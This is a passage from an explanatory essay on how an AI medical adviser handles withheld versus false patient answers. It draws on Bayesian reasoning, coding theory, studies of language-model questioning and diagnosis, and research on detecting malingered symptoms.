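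Questions can also work better against a liar who makes mistakes. In a similar example about laboratory tests on a Roman pot, Gunn and colleagues note that if the faulty tests still carry a little information, confidence falls at first and then recovers as results accumulate. A later section covers questions designed to catch such liars.

### What an outside test adds

Suppose the adviser stops after two yes answers and orders a test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. The patient's honesty has no effect on the result. About 64 of the 71 ill patients test positive, and so do about 19 of the 187 who are not ill. A positive result raises the probability of illness from 28% to 77%, and a negative one lowers it to 4%.

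Unlike further yes answers, further tests keep adding information if their errors are independent. A second positive result of the same quality would raise the figure from 77% to 97%.

The patient's answers are still useful, because a positive test without them would raise the probability from 10% to only 50%.

### Why a withheld symptom is different

If a patient doesn't mention either symptom and the adviser never asks, the estimate stays at 10%. This can still do harm, as when the adviser suggested ibuprofen to the woman on warfarin, relying on what is true of most people with a headache. But no false answer prevents the adviser from correcting the estimate. If the patient can be relied on to answer truthfully when asked, one yes raises the estimate from 10% to 47%, and a second raises it to 88%.

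A false denial misleads the adviser more than a missing answer but less than a false "yes". In this example, if the adviser believes a false "no", the probability of illness falls from 10% to 2.4%, whereas a false "yes" would raise it to 47%. Most patients don't have the illness and would have said no anyway, so the adviser learns little from a denial and is misled only slightly if it is false. This may be one reason denial had an effect closer to that of withholding than of fabricating in the founding experiment. This reasoning would not hold for a symptom that the adviser strongly expected to find.

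### Witnesses who share a story

People tend to believe a story whose parts fit together, and the details of an invented illness can fit together very well. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) asks when a good fit is a reason for belief. In its example, one witness reports that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports support one another strongly if the witnesses learned of them independently, but provide little support if the witnesses had a chance to agree on a story or if two of them merely drew conclusions from the jacket.

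Bovens and Hartmann count witnesses as independent only if, given whether a fact is true, the chance that a witness reports it does not depend on any other fact or report. The witnesses must also be more reliable than chance, because agreement between people who answer at random is a coincidence. According to Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), philosophers have similarly concluded from formal work on coherence that each report must support a claim individually before agreement between reports adds anything.

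When a patient reports fever, headache and a stiff neck, all three reports come from the same person. If the patient is honest, the symptoms can still support one another, because each answer depends on a different fact about the body. If the patient has decided to describe meningitis, all three answers depend on that decision, and their agreement shows only that the patient knows what meningitis looks like.

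Bovens and Hartmann add that someone who always lies would be very informative to a listener who knew it, because the listener could reverse every answer. But in a consultation, the adviser does not know which patients are lying, or about what.

### Erasures and errors

Engineers who send data over noisy lines face a related problem, and they can calculate precisely how much harder errors are to repair than gaps. They use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it after damage. The simplest code sends every digit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. It can repair two unreadable digits, called erasures, but only one wrong digit. If the receiver gets "?1?", the original must have been 111. If 000 is sent and one digit arrives wrong, the receiver may get 010, and a majority vote correctly gives 0. But if 111 is sent and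 two digits arrive wrong, the receiver may also get 010, and the vote gives 0 when the answer should be 1.

In general, the amount of damage a code can repair depends on its minimum distance d, the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. *The Fundamental Question* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2014) explains that a code can repair d − 1 erasures but only ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. The triple code has d = 3, so it repairs two erasures or one error. Erasures must wipe out every position where two messages differ to hide which one the sender meant. Errors need to change only half of those positions, because the damaged message is then as close to the wrong original as to the right one.

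The rule holds for any pattern of errors, even one chosen by an enemy, as long as the number of errors stays within the limit. Guruswami and colleagues point out that error correction is impossible without some limit. Three changes turn 000 into 111, which is also a valid message, so the receiver can't detect the damage. Random noise seldom turns one valid message into another, but a patient with a consistent false story does. The rule also assumes that the receiver has no other information about the message, whereas a blood test provides some.

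In one respect, the comparison makes missing information look easier to repair than it is. An erased digit leaves a visible gap that shows the receiver where to look, but an adviser that has never asked about medicines has no sign that the patient's warfarin is missing from the record.

Mathematicians have also studied how to question a liar. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an item and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) analyses a version in which the answerer may lie up to a fixed share of the time. If the questioner can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, they can still win as long as less than a third of the answers are lies. If the answerer sees all the questions in advance, the limit drops to a quarter. Above the limit, no number of questions can guarantee a win.

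The kind of question also matters. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, showed that asking whether the unknown number is smaller than a given number works up to the same one-third limit, but asking about one binary digit at a time fails once there are enough possible numbers.

These results show that good questions can completely repair false information if the lies are few enough, and that questions that adapt to the answers can cope with more lies than a fixed questionnaire can. But a consultation is harder than Twenty Questions, where the answerer knows the item and could answer any question about it correctly. A patient does not know the diagnosis, and even honest patients with the same illness give different answers.

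### Language models use what they are given

So far the argument has assumed an adviser that reasons perfectly, but language models have a further weakness. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) illustrates it with a passage about the Normans. If a user asks how many settlements the Normans controlled, and the passage does not give the number, the model replies that the information is missing. If the user instead asks for the total population "given that" the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, the model multiplies the two numbers and answers 4,800, even though the passage supports neither number.

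Madiraju tested this by adding one claim to each of a set of school mathematics problems that did not support it. Some claims were usable, meaning they gave the model a number to calculate with, such as the price at which a character sold each item. Others were inert, such as a claim that the character was born in Ohio. A model that checked claims against the problem should have objected to both kinds equally often. Four fairly small models each answered 150 questions of each kind. The table shows the results for claims about a person named in the problem.

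| Model | Said the question was unanswerable: inert claim | Said the question was unanswerable: usable claim | Gave an answer: inert claim | Gave an answer: usable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Some responses hedged and then answered, so the rates do not add up to 100%. The same pattern appeared when the claim was about someone who was not in the problem. In one example, a model that had received only the fact that Jones was born in Ohio replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question included an invented price of $3, the same model calculated a total of $42 without comment.

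Another of Madiraju's experiments comes closer to comparing missing with false information, though only in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B. Madiraju took a chain of reasoning and either deleted one intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one. When the number was missing near the end of the chain, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% when the number was wrong. Near the beginning, the figures were 41.6% and 18.6%. The model could have checked the wrong numbers against the problem, but it flagged only 34% of them.

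People often say "given that" to set up a hypothetical, and a helpful listener goes along with it. Nobody had told the models in the main experiment to reject unsupported claims, so $42 was a good answer to the question about Jones. Madiraju accepts this and concludes only that whether a model checks a claim depends heavily on whether the claim is usable, and not that models fail to check when asked.

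The defence that models were only accepting a hypothetical does not cover the cases where they wrote that the passage itself contained the invented claim. It is also weaker for the wrong intermediate numbers, because those contradicted the problem.

When a patient reports a stiff neck as fact, doctors also start by believing it, and they are usually right to. This becomes dangerous when no later step questions the claim. Madiraju tried adding such a step by telling Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions that the model correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was a single prompt on a small model, so a better prompt or model might do well.

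### Do larger models have the same habit?

In Madiraju's main experiment, the drop in objections shrank as models grew, from 30 points to 12 in the Gemma family and from 20 to 15 in the Qwen family. The largest model had 26 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. Evidence from other tests is mixed.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked each of several chatbots 100 questions containing false claims about the news. GPT-5 accepted the false claim 64% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting them, did so 20% of the time. The chatbots could search for information, but they tended to look for material that fitted the user's account instead of checking whether it was true. Similarly, in *DynamicDx*, an altered history led the model to order the wrong tests.

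*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Five models agreed with a false claim in a question in at most 8.3% of responses under any combination of model, text length and format. They also never invented an answer when the fact was absent. However, the models refused to answer more often as the texts grew longer, so low agreement does not necessarily mean they spotted the error.

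Researchers wrote the questions for both of those tests. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instead used 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Small models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether a question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84, so it rated most of the flawed ones as sound too.

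These experiments make it plausible that a model will build on an invented symptom without questioning it, though this tendency varies between models and tasks. None of the experiments involved patients, and they do not show how often the strongest current models would do this in a consultation.

### Checkers are better at spotting falsehoods than gaps

The pattern can reverse when a language model checks finished work instead of answering a question. Madiraju expected models in this role to be more lenient towards invented facts than towards missing steps. The three smaller models showed no difference, but the largest flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact and only 4.7% of those missing a step. Some of the deleted steps were easy to infer, so passing those solutions was not always a mistake.

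In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when six models checked written reasoning about moral dilemmas presented with pictures. The models caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details, but only 30–68% of omissions. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt listing the possible types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but also raised false alarms to 50%.

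The most relevant medical evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check such notes against the transcript. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often a checker scored the flawed note below the correct one. Across eight checker designs, this happened 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement and 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

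Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission is hard to find because it leaves no text to point at. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes, while the best of the ordinary scoring designs caught 8.3%, with false alarms on 6.5%. They also describe earlier work outside medicine in which models found deletions more easily once researchers marked where the text had been, which turned an unnoticed gap into what engineers call an erasure.

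It is less clear whether people have the same blind spot. The 800 people in the experiment by Park and colleagues caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions and errors about equally often, each between a quarter and a third of the time.

These checkers usually had the original transcript, picture or problem to compare the statement with, which an adviser in the middle of a consultation lacks. When Fox and colleagues gave one of their checkers medical texts without a transcript, it still ranked the correct version above the flawed one about 83% of the time, but the flaws were clinical mistakes. An invented stiff neck, by contrast, is an ordinary symptom that this patient does not have, and a checker with only the conversation has nothing to compare it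 with.

A checker faces a different problem when information is missing. Some conversations in case 084 never mentioned medicines, and a second model rereading them might well not have noticed the gap. A fixed list of topics that every consultation must cover would have shown a blank beside "medicines", which the adviser could have filled by asking.

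## How much missing information does better questioning recover?

One question about medicines was enough to solve case 084, but a system cannot ask every patient about everything, so it has to choose which questions are worth the patient's time. A designer can give the system a fixed checklist, tell the language model to ask for whatever it needs, or have the system calculate which question would yield the most information.

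### Calculating the most useful question

Suppose a man reports an attack of dizziness, and the adviser considers positional vertigo and a transient ischaemic attack equally likely. Suppose also, for illustration, that 90% of patients with vertigo would say the attack began when they moved their head, compared with 10% of patients with a transient ischaemic attack. Asking the man about this would raise the probability of vertigo from 50% to 90% if he said yes and lower it to 10% if he said no. Asking whether he felt sick would help much less. If 60% of patients with vertigo and 40% of patients with a transient ischaemic attack would say yes, his answer would move the probability only to 60% or 40%.

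Entropy puts a number on the adviser's uncertainty. If p is the probability of each explanation still in play:

Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

An even choice between two explanations has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. A question is useful to the extent that it should reduce entropy, averaged over the answers the patient might give:

Expected information gain = entropy now − Σ (probability of an answer × entropy after that answer)

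Either answer about head movement leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Either answer about feeling sick leaves 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.03. The adviser therefore asks about head movement, updates the probabilities, and repeats the calculation. Later questions have a smaller expected gain even when they are equally good, because less uncertainty remains. If the man says yes, a second question of the same quality has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits.

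The adviser should stop asking when no remaining question is worth the time and patience it would take. A question's worth depends on whether the answer could change the decision, not just on how many bits of information it would provide. The adviser needs to know if the woman with a headache takes blood thinners, because that determines whether ibuprofen is safe for her. But the answer reveals almost nothing about the cause of her headache, so a system that tries only to narrow down the diagnosis would rank the question near the bottom.

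*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) automated this procedure for diagnosis. A language model lists the possible illnesses with its confidence in each. For each illness, it writes a question whose answer could support that illness and count against the current favourite, and it adds one question about an illness not yet on the list. The system then calculates how a yes and a no to each question would change the probabilities. It scores the questions, with extra credit for separating unrelated illnesses, asks the one with the best score, and updates the list after the reply.

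In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest, caused by an inflamed pancreas. When the model chose its own questions, it asked about his heart, legs and breathing, asked twice about differences in pulse between his arms, and diagnosed a heart problem. When it used the calculation, it asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or been drinking alcohol, and it diagnosed him correctly.

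Across 469 cases with most of the clinical information removed, the calculation raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3-70B by 5.7 points compared with letting the model choose its own questions, and by 26.9 points compared with asking nothing. Letting the model choose its own questions therefore accounted for about 21 of the 27 points. With the stronger GPT-5.1, the calculation added only 1.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the set of cases. Stronger models may already choose reasonable questions without it.

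### Telling a model to ask more

Asking questions has not always improved accuracy. In MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, one program played a patient with a complete medical record, and a language model playing the doctor decided whether to ask another question or give its answer. According to PromptLayer's *MEDIQ*, a software company's summary of the work, simply prompting models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to ask questions lowered their accuracy. Wong and colleagues tested newer models that started with very little information, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

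More rounds of questions also help less than one might hope. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AR-Bench, a set of puzzles that a model can solve only by gathering information. The model questions five suspects about a murder, asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, or guesses a four-digit number and learns how many digits it got right. The model has 25 rounds, and a progress score tracks how much of the solution it has uncovered.

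The progress score rose by an average of 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Some slowing is normal, as in the dizziness example, but these models slowed down with much still to discover. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o had a progress score of 51.2% on the murders and 44.0% on the strange stories. Giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds raised its success at guessing numbers from 8% to 18% and did little for the other two tasks.

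The models struggled mostly because they asked poor questions. They asked suspects whether they had noticed "anything unusual", or repeated digits that earlier feedback had ruled out. Undergraduates did far better on the same puzzles, so the missing information could be found.

Detailed instructions on how to ask questions did not help the models. An earlier method that chooses questions by calculating uncertainty did not help either, and when Zhou and colleagues tried it with the small Llama-3.1-8B, the model did worse than with no method. The method needs a list of possible answers to eliminate, and a strange story has no such list. It suits diagnosis better because a doctor can usually list the main candidates, although the right illness may be missing. The models in AR-Bench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

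### More facts do not always mean a better diagnosis

In the founding experiment, each model both asked the questions and made the diagnosis, so a model that was good at diagnosis could make up for asking poor questions. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two jobs. In its benchmark, MAQuE, different models questioned simulated patients for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 then made every diagnosis from the transcripts. A judge model rated information coverage from 0 to 1.

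| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Coverage | Accuracy of GPT-5's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (main complaint only) | 0 | – | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.1 | 0.23 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 0.29 | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.7 | 0.39 | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.37 | 69.2% |
| Nobody (full case supplied) | 0 | – | 85.2% |

Accuracy was 44.8 points higher with the full case than with only the main complaint. GPT-4o's questions closed nearly two-thirds of that gap with a coverage score of only 0.37, and Gemini closed 60% with three fewer questions and even lower coverage. A few well-chosen facts evidently account for most of the gain. The last third was harder to recover, and GPT-4o did not reach full-case accuracy even with 20 rounds.

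Gong and colleagues found that models with similar diagnostic skill differed widely in the quality of their questions, and that some models trained for medicine were among the worst at asking them. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, likewise separate failures to gather evidence from failures to reason about it.

Gong and colleagues also made the patients more realistic in stages, this time with the smaller GPT-4o-Mini both asking and diagnosing.

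| Simulated patient | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.513 | 57.6% |
| Gives no more than three facts per reply | 0.438 | 56.8% |
| Also speaks vaguely, in everyday language | 0.397 | 52.0% |
| Also forgets, misunderstands or gets upset | 0.395 | 51.4% |

Shorter replies reduced the model's coverage a good deal but its accuracy by less than one point. Vague language then reduced coverage by less, but accuracy by nearly five points. So the model can miss facts without much harm, and it can also do worse when it obtains nearly as many facts but they are harder to interpret. In the founding experiment, vague patients did no harm on average. GPT-4o-Mini may have had more trouble because it is a weaker model than the five tested there.

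When Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-Mini a checklist of topics to cover before finishing (demographics, symptoms, medical history and examination results), its coverage fell from 0.395 to 0.350 and its accuracy from 51.4% to 48.6%. They attribute the decline to a loss of flexibility. The limit of ten rounds probably contributed, because the model used almost all of them, and each round spent on a standard topic left one fewer for following up a promising answer.

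This is evidence against one kind of checklist, a prompt given to a small model with little time. A form the patient fills in beforehand would not use any rounds. The experiment also scored only the diagnosis, and a doctor's checklist includes some items for other reasons. In MAQuE, a question about warfarin would count as a wasted round if the drug had nothing to do with the headache.

### Knowing when to stop

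In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases. Accuracy was 12.75% lower when the models had to gather the evidence than when they received the full case, mainly because they often stopped asking too soon and asked inefficient questions.

Most benchmarks measure whether a model reaches the right answer, and some also count its questions. *A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) describes Q4Dx, which focuses mainly on efficiency. Its artificial cases start with 100%, 80% or 50% of the patient's symptoms, and it records how many questions a model needs to reach the correct diagnosis and how directly it gets there. Unlike a final accuracy score, a question count can show that a model kept asking after it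 had the answer. But a system in use does not know the correct diagnosis, so it needs some other sign that it has enough information.

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found that when a model is asked whether it has enough information, its answer can change from one run to the next. They gave a model a passage saying that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 because of a tour, and asked how much the band had earned from the tour. On one run the model answered that the passage was sufficient, and on another that the figure might include other income.

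Jain and Garimella asked a small model five times what was missing from a passage, took the most typical reply, and had a stronger model check whether the passage really lacked it. This produced better judgements on most of their tests. On questions about BBC articles, accuracy rose to 79%, from 67% for the better of two existing methods. On two other sets of questions, the approach did much worse than those methods, with 58% against 78% in one of them. These tests all used written passages, where the question at least makes clear what to look for, whereas an adviser deciding whether to end a consultation has to judge whether a topic nobody has raised would matter.

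### Misstated problems in business planning

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as production, deliveries and staffing. Language models can now turn a manager's description of a problem into equations and solve them, but the solution is only as good as the description. She, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The First Step of Decision Making*, give the example of a production planner who reports the factory's normal capacity and forgets the overtime already scheduled. The system may then recommend paying another company for work the factory could do itself.

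She and colleagues took standard planning problems and had a language model rewrite them as an uncertain user might, with facts left out or misstated. Their 414 test descriptions contained 1,128 errors. The rest of the description gave enough information to correct 533 of them, for example when another sentence stated the exact total. Correcting the other 595 required information from the user. If the user gives a budget of "approximately 80", for instance, the word "approximately" hints that the figure may be wrong, but a model can't work out from it that the true figure is 100.

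Even when the text did not contain enough information to correct an error, a model that She and colleagues had trained on similar descriptions gave the intended correction in 80% of cases. It had presumably learned what kinds of problems and errors the software tended to produce. Guessing this way would be much riskier with a real factory.

When the text was not enough, a second model, GPT-5.5, questioned a simulated user. The model could ask again, finalise the description, or pass the problem to a person. It fully repaired 1,465 of the 1,615 repairable descriptions, after about two replies on average. It did this even when the user's first reply was incomplete or mistaken.

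Questioning also corrected some false statements. In one case the description gave an investment budget of $3,500, and two replies from the user established that it was $3,000. This is an exception to the claim that questioning cannot repair false information, and probably a common one. The user had made an honest mistake and could look up the right figure in records. Someone who believed the wrong figure and had no records to check would repeat it.

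The model recovered and applied 97.9% of the facts it needed but got only 90.7% of the descriptions completely right, because a description also fails if the model drops a correct detail or adds a new error while editing. In a smaller test without instructions to preserve what was already correct, it recovered and applied 99.4% of the facts but got only 84% of the descriptions completely right. When the same test included those instructions, it got an average of 93% of the descriptions right, though results varied by several points between runs.

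By one estimate, questioning raised the share of planning problems solved correctly from 47.1% to 73.2%. The researchers combined results from separately recorded stages instead of running the whole system from start to finish, and they assumed that unnecessary questions did no harm. The gain is large enough that it would probably persist in a full test, but real users would be slower and less cooperative than the simulated one.

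### What happened with real people

The best evidence from real people is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

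In the trial, people using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, based on the answers they wrote down at the end. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases during the conversations with participants, and named one 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios.

About 26 percentage points were therefore lost between the full scenario and the model's side of the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Better questioning could reduce the first loss but would do little for the second, because the participant had already seen a correct suggestion and did not use it. Choosing among the suggestions was hard, since the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct.

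Missing information does not fully explain the first loss either. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. But models also misinterpreted information they did receive. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

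The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions and give clearer explanations. But nearly all the other evidence on questioning comes from simulated patients, who may be a poor guide to how real people behave. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well in different scenarios from the real participants.

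### Facts the patient does not have

The participants in that trial had every relevant fact on the page, but patients often lack some of the facts because nobody has done the tests yet. Wong and colleagues measured how much each kind of information matters by removing one kind at a time from complete cases. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 without scans and other images, 7.2 without symptoms, and 1.1 without past illnesses.

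Their system appeared to recover much of this by asking questions, which raised accuracy by 23.7 points on the cases with no images. But the simulated patient answered from the clinical records, which still held the results. In one sample question, the system asked a 17-year-old girl with stomach pain whether a urine test had shown white blood cells, which a real patient at home could not have answered.

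*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports an experiment that kept the patient's knowledge separate from the test results. GPT-4o wrote its own answers to 218 questions from a self-assessment exam for neurosurgeons. With the full written case, it was right 78.4% of the time. When it could only question a simulated patient, its accuracy fell to 30.3%. When it could also ask a second program for objective data, its accuracy rose to 61.8%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The benefit was smaller with multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.4%.

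Neurosurgery depends unusually heavily on scans, so these losses are probably larger than in general practice. Even so, questioning can recover only facts that the patient knows and is willing to give. A scan that nobody has taken is also missing information, but filling that gap requires outside data, which is the remedy proposed for false information.

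## Can a false answer be exposed without outside data?

A blood test takes time, and someone typing to a chatbot at night has no access to a laboratory. An adviser that could catch most false answers from the conversation alone would need outside data much less often. Luo and colleagues doubt that questioning can do this, although one good question was enough in cases 079 and 084. Many liars are too careless to answer exactly as an honest patient would, and psychologists who assess injury and disability claims have designed questions that liars are likely to get wrong.

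Intuition is a poor substitute for such questions. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which researchers sent six actors to a treatment facility to fake post-traumatic stress disorder. The clinicians did not notice them at first. Once the clinicians knew that some patients were acting, they identified half of the actors but wrongly suspected a slightly larger share of the genuine patients, 57%. The experiment included only six actors, but it suggests that a general warning makes clinicians suspicious of genuine patients as well as fakers.

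### Questions that catch people who overdo it

A symptom validity test uses questions about symptoms that genuine patients rarely have. Someone who is faking usually doesn't know which symptoms are rare, and claims too many of them. One of the most widely used tests is the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), on which 36% of ordinary clinical patients scored above the cut-off. It has 75 true-or-false statements, 15 each on psychosis, neurological problems, memory loss, low intelligence and mood. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* gives the example "When I can't remember something, hints do not help".

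The score is the number of unlikely symptoms a person claims. The test's developers treated a score above 14 as not credible. Many translations use a score above 16 instead, because the lower cut-off flagged too many honest people. At the higher cut-off, about 91% of people who feign symptoms score above 16 (the test's sensitivity), and about 65% of honest people score 16 or below (its specificity).

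A feigner is therefore about 2.6 times as likely as an honest person to get a high score (0.91 / 0.35). The probability that a high scorer is feigning also depends on how common feigning is. *Experts’ Failure* quotes estimates of 10–30% for both legal cases and psychiatric outpatients.

| Share of people who feign | Probability of feigning after a high score | Probability of feigning after a low score |
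|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2% |
| 30% | 53% | 6% |

A low score is good evidence of honesty, at least for the kinds of symptom the test covers, but a high score is only weak evidence of feigning, and perhaps weaker still among real patients. In their review of clinical patients, Puente-López and colleagues cite earlier estimates of specificity in this group of only 0.37–0.59. They add that these estimates were based on the assumption that every patient was honest, so some of the patients counted as false positives may have been feigning.

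The questionnaire also looks more accurate in experiments with volunteers told to fake symptoms than in real cases. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* used a cut-off of 14 or more, which flagged every volunteer told to fake and 17% of the comparison group. Among real forensic psychiatric cases, the same cut-off flagged 77% of suspected malingerers but also 51% of the comparison patients. A higher cut-off would flag fewer honest patients but miss more malingerers. *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (2014), a review of earlier studies, recommends combining the questionnaire with other tests.

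Hope of gain does not explain every high score on a symptom validity test. In *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests*, Dandachi-FitzGerald, Hoes and colleagues (2026) studied 168 hospital patients, 26.2% of whom scored above the cut-off. Scores rose with alexithymia, which is difficulty in working out what one feels (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was still 0.35 among the 84 patients who said they did not expect the clinician to help them with matters such as work, housing or money.

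A more basic limit is that the test measures how someone reports symptoms in general, while an AI adviser needs to know whether one particular symptom is real. A woman who claims twenty unlikely symptoms may still have a stiff neck. Her score would be a reason to examine her, but it could not replace the examination.

### What happens when the liar knows the test

Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*, tested how easily people can learn to beat the SIMS. They asked 224 students to imagine that a car accident had left them anxious and depressed. In this scenario, the students had mostly recovered but had to pretend their symptoms were still severe to get compensation. Each group of 44 or 45 students received different help.

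| What the students received | Caught by a score above 14 | Caught by a score above 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario only | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| A description of real anxiety and depression | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| A warning not to overdo it | 81.8% | 59.1% |
| The description and the warning | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| An explanation of how symptom validity tests work | 77.8% | 57.8% |

The two cut-offs wrongly flagged about 18% and 10% of the 58 real accident patients in the comparison group. Knowing more about the illness did not help the students, and they seem to have exaggerated just as freely. Being told about the trap did help, though at the higher cut-off the difference between the first group and the last was only nine people.

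The coached students made a different mistake by being so careful that they averaged 6.9 on a standard depression questionnaire, compared with 20.9 for the real patients. An examiner who compared the two questionnaires might have wondered why people seeking compensation for depression scored so low. This is a good reason to combine tests, but it also shows that the examiner is relying on liars to make mistakes. An AI adviser that put the same trap questions to millions of users would probably end up coaching them to avoid the traps.

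A test with 75 unusual statements is also too long for an ordinary consultation about a headache. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* (McMahon, Craig and Cameron, 2025) tested something closer to such a consultation, a ten-question telephone interview about pain and recovery. It compared 40 injured workers with 40 uninjured people who each faked an injury twice. A cut-off that flagged only 5% of the injured workers caught 25% of the faked interviews. Ordinary questions can therefore reveal some exaggeration, but most of the faked interviews went undetected at that cut-off.

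### Asking for details that somebody could check

The verifiability approach relies on a dilemma that liars face. They need details to sound convincing, but naming a person, place or time could give them away, so they tend to offer details that nobody can check. An interviewer can make this tendency more obvious by warning all interviewees that someone may check what they say. Honest people then add checkable details, while liars have few to add.

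Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, tried this on 410 adults in Italy. Half said they had once tested positive for COVID-19 and half said they never had. Each wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick-leave certificate, describing their symptoms, how they caught the virus, what medicines they took and whom they met. Those who had never tested positive invented these details. About half of each group received the warning before writing.

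Two coders who did not know who was lying then counted the details. They marked a detail as checkable if, for example, it involved a doctor's appointment, a prescription, a named companion, a phone call or a pill that would show up in a blood test.

| Group | Details in total | Checkable details | Average checkable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, warned | 25.3 | 11.0 | 48% |
| Lying, warned | 14.9 | 2.3 | 18% |
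| Honest, not warned | 19.0 | 4.7 | 27% |
| Lying, not warned | 9.1 | 2.4 | 28% |

The warning more than doubled the number of checkable details honest people gave but did not increase the number from liars. Without the warning, honest people still gave about twice as many checkable details as liars, but they also wrote about twice as much, so the proportion of checkable details did not help tell the two groups apart.

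These results may overstate the effect. The gap between the two warned groups is about four standard deviations, and on the scale Puente-López and colleagues used in their coaching study, 1.5 is already very large. Many participants knew the researchers, and none gained anything by lying well. Earlier studies of feigned illness did not find that liars could be identified by the number of checkable details they gave. In one, the warning led people to invent such details, and their statements became longer than the honest ones.

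Ribatti and colleagues suggest that their method worked better because COVID-19 is a distinct event with a test date and a quarantine period, whereas earlier studies asked about general symptoms or chronic conditions. An honest patient whose headache began this morning while they were home alone might have no comparable details that anyone could check.

The researchers separated the groups without checking any details against outside data, but the warning works only if liars believe that someone could check. An adviser with no access to records would be bluffing, and a user who realised this could name any pharmacy. The method also would not help with honest mistakes. A patient who has mistaken muscle pain for a stiff neck can truthfully give the time of her doctor's appointment and the name of the friend who drove her there, but still report the wrong symptom.

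### Do language models notice false statements unprompted?

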